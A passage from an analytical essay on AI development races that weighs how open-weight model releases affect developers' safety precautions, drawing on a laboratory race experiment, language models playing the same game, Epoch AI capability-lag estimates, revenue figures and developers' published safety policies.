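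The smaller prize can have more effect than the narrower capability gap if few developers can build on the release. Customers can use a cheap model through any company that hosts it, while a developer needs chips and staff to train a successor. If the other serious contenders already have better models, the release lowers prices without bringing anyone closer to the leader. A licence that allowed cheap hosting but prevented competitors from training on the model would have a similar effect, if it could be enforced.

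A release's net effect on risk can also change over time. Rents may fall within weeks, while recipients need months to turn the published model into a stronger one, so the leader might take more care at first and less once its new rivals catch up. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last 3 months of an 18-month period. A release early in that period would raise risk mainly by leaving rivals close behind the leader at the end, and lower it mainly by changing what developers expect about sharing the final system.

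## Evidence from experiments and from AI developers

These break-even figures are useful only if developers respond to a narrower gap and a smaller prize as the models assume. The closest thing to a direct test is a laboratory race between people. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants, and 340 finished the task.

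Pairs of participants played the Safe and Unsafe race described earlier. Choosing Unsafe moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. Players could see their rival's last choice and how far each company had got.

In each round, the two companies earned 1 unit each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each.

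Choosing Unsafe also raised the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback, which wiped out all its earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied for first faced this risk, so a player who finished behind kept its round payments however often it had chosen Unsafe.

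### What the theory predicts for this game

The race lasts nine rounds on average, so two players who always choose Safe can each expect 9 units in round payments and half the prize, or 59 in total. The table compares this with the expected totals when one or both players always choose Unsafe.

| Risk cap | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
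| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Under the 10 percent cap, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Under the other two caps, each player does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria.

If players can react to each other, the predictions change, and always playing Safe is never an equilibrium. A player whose rival always plays Safe can choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even under the 90 percent cap, the risk in a nine-round race is only 10 percent, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

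A player can also gain by deliberately falling behind. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe afterwards ends up half a step behind, so it never faces the setback. It keeps 16.6 units on average, compared with 6.8 for playing Unsafe from the start under the 90 percent cap.

With these strategies included, players start with Unsafe in equilibrium under the 10 and 60 percent caps. Under the 90 percent cap, they start with Safe and then copy each other, so both keep playing Safe. A version of the theory in which players gradually imitate successful strategies predicts Unsafe play in 99, 98 and 2 percent of choices under the three caps, respectively.

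The participants responded to risk much less than this. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time under the 10 percent cap and 56 percent of the time under both the 60 and 90 percent caps. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60 and 90 percent caps, and found no significant difference. The 10 percent group, which they added later, played Unsafe significantly more often. Participants' appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race.

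### Behind, level and ahead

The experiment's title refers to a result that the researchers had not planned to test. They used 2,888 choices to estimate how the odds of playing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) changed with a player's position. The effect of position depended on what the two players had done in the previous round. The next table, calculated from the coefficients of the fullest regression, sets the odds for a player who is level with the opponent at 1 in each row.

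| Choices in the previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 1.34 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | 1.08 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Only the player played Unsafe | 0.84 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Both played Unsafe | 0.81 | 1 | 1.23 |

After two Safe choices, players who were behind took more risk and players who were ahead took less, as the models with reckless laggards predict. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern reverses. The effect after two Safe choices is only just statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first choice. When the researchers ignored previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

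Some of this may come from who gets ahead. Players take the lead by choosing Unsafe, so many leaders are people who would choose it anyway. That could hide a real tendency for a lead to make people more careful. Leads were not assigned at random, so the results can't separate the two effects.

A rival's last move predicted Unsafe play better than how close the rival was. The odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had played Unsafe in the regression that ignored differences between the rows. In the analysis planned before the experiment, which allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high if the player had just chosen Safe, and the difference narrowly missed significance. If developers behave similarly, a leader might react more to signs that a rival is cutting corners than to how close the rival is.

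### The prize never changed

Every pair competed for the same prize of 100 units, so the experiment gives no evidence on the effect of prize size and can't compare it with the effect of the capability gap. Its evidence on the capability gap is weak.

In the model behind the experiment, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the effect of the prize depends on how large it is per round compared with the ordinary income from a round. In one example, the prize is 10,000 and each round earns 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize comes to 100 a round, far more than the ordinary income, but if it takes a million rounds, the prize comes to 0.01 a round and hardly matters. With a 60 percent chance of a setback, companies that ignore safety take over the population in a short race, while careful ones do better in a long race.

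When the prize is much larger than ordinary income, its exact size doesn't affect the result, because halving it halves the payoff from every strategy. An Unsafe company that moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one is better off only if its chance of avoiding a setback, multiplied by 1.5, is more than 1. Two careful companies are therefore jointly better off than two Unsafe ones once the risk exceeds one third, but competition favours careful companies only when the risk exceeds about 78 percent. These thresholds change only if the prize is small enough for ordinary income to matter too.

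In the laboratory race, the prize made up about 85 percent of what two Safe players could expect to earn. We can calculate from the game's payoffs how far it would have to fall to change a prediction. Under the 60 percent cap, two players who always choose Unsafe each get

0.4 × (half the prize + 18),

where 18 is what nine rounds of mutual Unsafe play pay. With a prize of 100, this is 27.2, more than the 16.6 that a player gets by deliberately staying half a step behind. The two amounts are equal at a prize of 47. Below that, always playing Unsafe is no longer the best reply to a rival who does the same. A second experiment with a prize of 40 could test whether people respond.

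### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* had language models play the game, again with a prize of 100. It varied the model, the risk cap, the number of players and the description of the executive in charge of each company.

Over the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Opus 5's 33 percent is an average across risk caps; it played Unsafe almost every time under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest.

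Being behind had no consistent effect either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When an instruction described its executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano, without such an instruction, chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position.

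The number of players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano's rate rose from 16 percent with three players to 27 percent with four, then fell to 22 percent with five. Adding a player also changed the round payments and lengthened the instructions, so even a steady rise would have been hard to attribute to the number of players alone.

These results depend heavily on the wording. Replacing the most cautious description of the executive with the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a test of whether it could follow the game, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Such models may not be weighing a lead against a prize at all, so their choices are poor evidence of how a company would weigh them.

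### How far behind open models are

Among real AI developers, the capability gap is easier to measure than the prize. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. Between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models on this index. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that the lag had averaged three months since 2023.

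The method takes the best open model on each day and finds the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The measured lag depends on how "clearly" is defined. The open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so a lenient test may count the open model as having caught up. If the open model's estimate has to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

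Open models may lag by even more than six months. They tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The four-to-seven-month lag on cybersecurity that Commey cites comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models at offensive tasks.

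Later figures don't show the gap closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a furniture assembly test in September and six to seven months on cybersecurity in October. These tests differ from the general index, so they don't establish that the gap has widened since May. Compared with these lags, the 64 days that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro looks like the low end of a wide range.

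The leader's gap to its closest rival was smaller than any of these lags. In Epoch AI's table for May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the top score, 159.4, and the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. OpenAI was less than 3 points ahead of Google and almost 8 ahead of Kimi K2.6. The release of Kimi's weights in April did not change OpenAI's lead over Google.

The top score had risen by about 1.1 points a month since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so OpenAI's lead over Google equaled roughly two and a half months of progress. If luck in the race amounts to 4 months, as in the earlier examples, the leader's gain from speed is already 91 percent of what it would be if the two were level. If a new release erased that lead, cutting the prize spread by 9 percent would keep the gain constant. The cut would have to be 30 percent if haste does harm only when the leader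 wins.

This is a rough conversion. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, and an unreleased model could change the order.

### Revenue and the size of the prize

There is much less evidence on the size of the prize. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, at more than $65 billion. They thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

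Cloutier and colleagues date the breakthrough of open models to the two months before they wrote, and say that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. If they are right, Anthropic built most of this business before it had a serious open competitor. The figure then shows how much revenue was at stake when those competitors arrived, but is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would keep.

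Revenue can also grow while rents shrink. If a developer's sales double from 30 to 60 while the cost of serving its customers rises from 15 to 50, what is left falls from 15 to 10. The developer must still pay for research and an ordinary return for investors out of that 10.

Open models may have reduced a developer's rent even if that rent rose. Suppose demand for AI triples, and a developer's rent grows from 10 to 20 while several open models compete for its customers. Without those models, its rent might have reached 30, in which case they reduced it by a third. To measure the effect, we would need to know what the developer would have earned without them.

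Prices for a fixed level of capability come closer to measuring competitive pressure. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that, on cyber tasks, open models cost much less to run than the older closed models they match. This limits what anyone can charge for the capability that closed models had several months ago. It has less effect on the price of the best current model, which has no open equivalent.

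Revenue from a single company, even the leader, can't show the prize spread in the race models, which is the difference between what the winner and the losers receive. A better measure would track how much business moves from one developer to another when they swap places at the top, and whether that amount falls after an open release.

Planned investment is a poor guide to whether the final prize, as opposed to today's commercial rents, has become smaller. It does reflect expectations about the future, since a company that spends heavily on data centres presumably expects a large reward. But the company might spend more because the reward has grown, because a rival has come closer, or because more customers want its current products, and a rising budget does not show which.

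### Policies that depend on rivals

Developers' policies give some evidence that they think about the capability gap. Anthropic's February 2026 policy ties pausing to a significant lead over its competitors, which matches Bostrom's point that a leader needs a long lead to pause. Such a rule depends on the closest rival, so the open release of a model further behind would not change what it requires.

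OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The condition depends on how dangerous the other developer's system is, so even a developer that is well behind could meet it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 150 on some scale. The leader is at 160 and needs strict safeguards. A laggard that releases a model at 151 has also crossed that threshold, even though it is 9 points behind.

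Open weights make this more likely, because users can run the model without the developer's controls. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work. Once such a model is available, a leader can argue that its own safeguards prevent less harm than before. Most race models leave out this argument. It concerns protection against misuse more than the speed of development, but it is another way that a laggard's release can lead the leader to take fewer precautions.

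The prize appears in neither condition. Profits may still have an influence, but a company is unlikely to announce that it will be more careful once it has less money to make. Companies' published policies are therefore better evidence about the effect of the gap than about the effect of the prize.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 while rivals were close behind. This counts against the strongest claim about close races, that pausing is never worthwhile for a developer. It is less of a problem for models in which luck helps decide the winner. With luck of 4 months and a lead of 2.5 months, a pause of half a month would lower the leader's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. The pause would be worthwhile if the developer valued the avoided harm at more than about 3 percent of the prize spread, which could easily be the case for a visible safety problem.

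We also can't tell from the pauses how strongly the gap matters. Either company might have stopped for longer with a bigger lead. If one expected the other to slow down too, it would have lost less by stopping than the calculation suggests. We would need to compare how companies with different leads responded to similar safety problems, and there have been too few pauses for that.

### Evidence that would separate the two effects

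With small changes, the laboratory race could separate the effect of the capability gap from the effect of the prize. Researchers could randomly assign each pair a prize of 100 or 40 and, separately, randomly give some players a head start. Differences in Unsafe play between the groups would then show each effect and whether the effect of the gap depends on the prize.

The head start would have to be large. A player who always chooses Unsafe gains half a step per round on a Safe rival, so they would overtake a rival with a two-step lead by the fifth round, before any race can end. With a five-step lead, the Safe player would lose only if the race lasted at least eleven rounds, which happens 26 percent of the time.

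Another group could compete for a split prize, with 70 units for the winner and 30 for the loser. The total would still be 100, but the difference between winning and losing would fall to 40. Comparing this group with one that competed for a single prize of 40 would show whether people respond only to that difference or also to how much they could lose in a setback, which only the winner faces. The same design could include a third player with no head start, to test the effect of another competitor.

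The most useful model releases for separating the two effects are those that change either the capability gap or the prize size and barely affect the other. An open model weaker than those the serious contenders already have can shrink the prize by taking customers from the leader, without bringing a rival closer. If the leader then tests its next model for longer, that would support the prize effect. An unexpected advance by a closed rival narrows the gap without adding a free product, although it may take some customers. If the leader then shortens its tests, the narrower gap is the more likely reason.

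Comparing companies could also help separate the effect of the capability gap from that of prize size. Suppose an open model is released and two developers are equally far ahead of it. One sells mainly to programmers who can switch to the open model, and the other earns its money from advertising, so the release threatens the first company's income much more. If only the first company changes its precautions, prize size is the better explanation, provided nothing else happened to that company at the same time.

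The hardest part would be measuring the precautions. The days between the end of training and release are easy to count, but that number can fall because testing tools have improved. Better measures would include which planned tests a developer skipped, how many serious problems it knew about at release, and how much computing power it gave to safety research. An outside evaluator could collect these before and after each major open release. Even then, with so few frontier developers, it would take many releases to tell the two effects apart.
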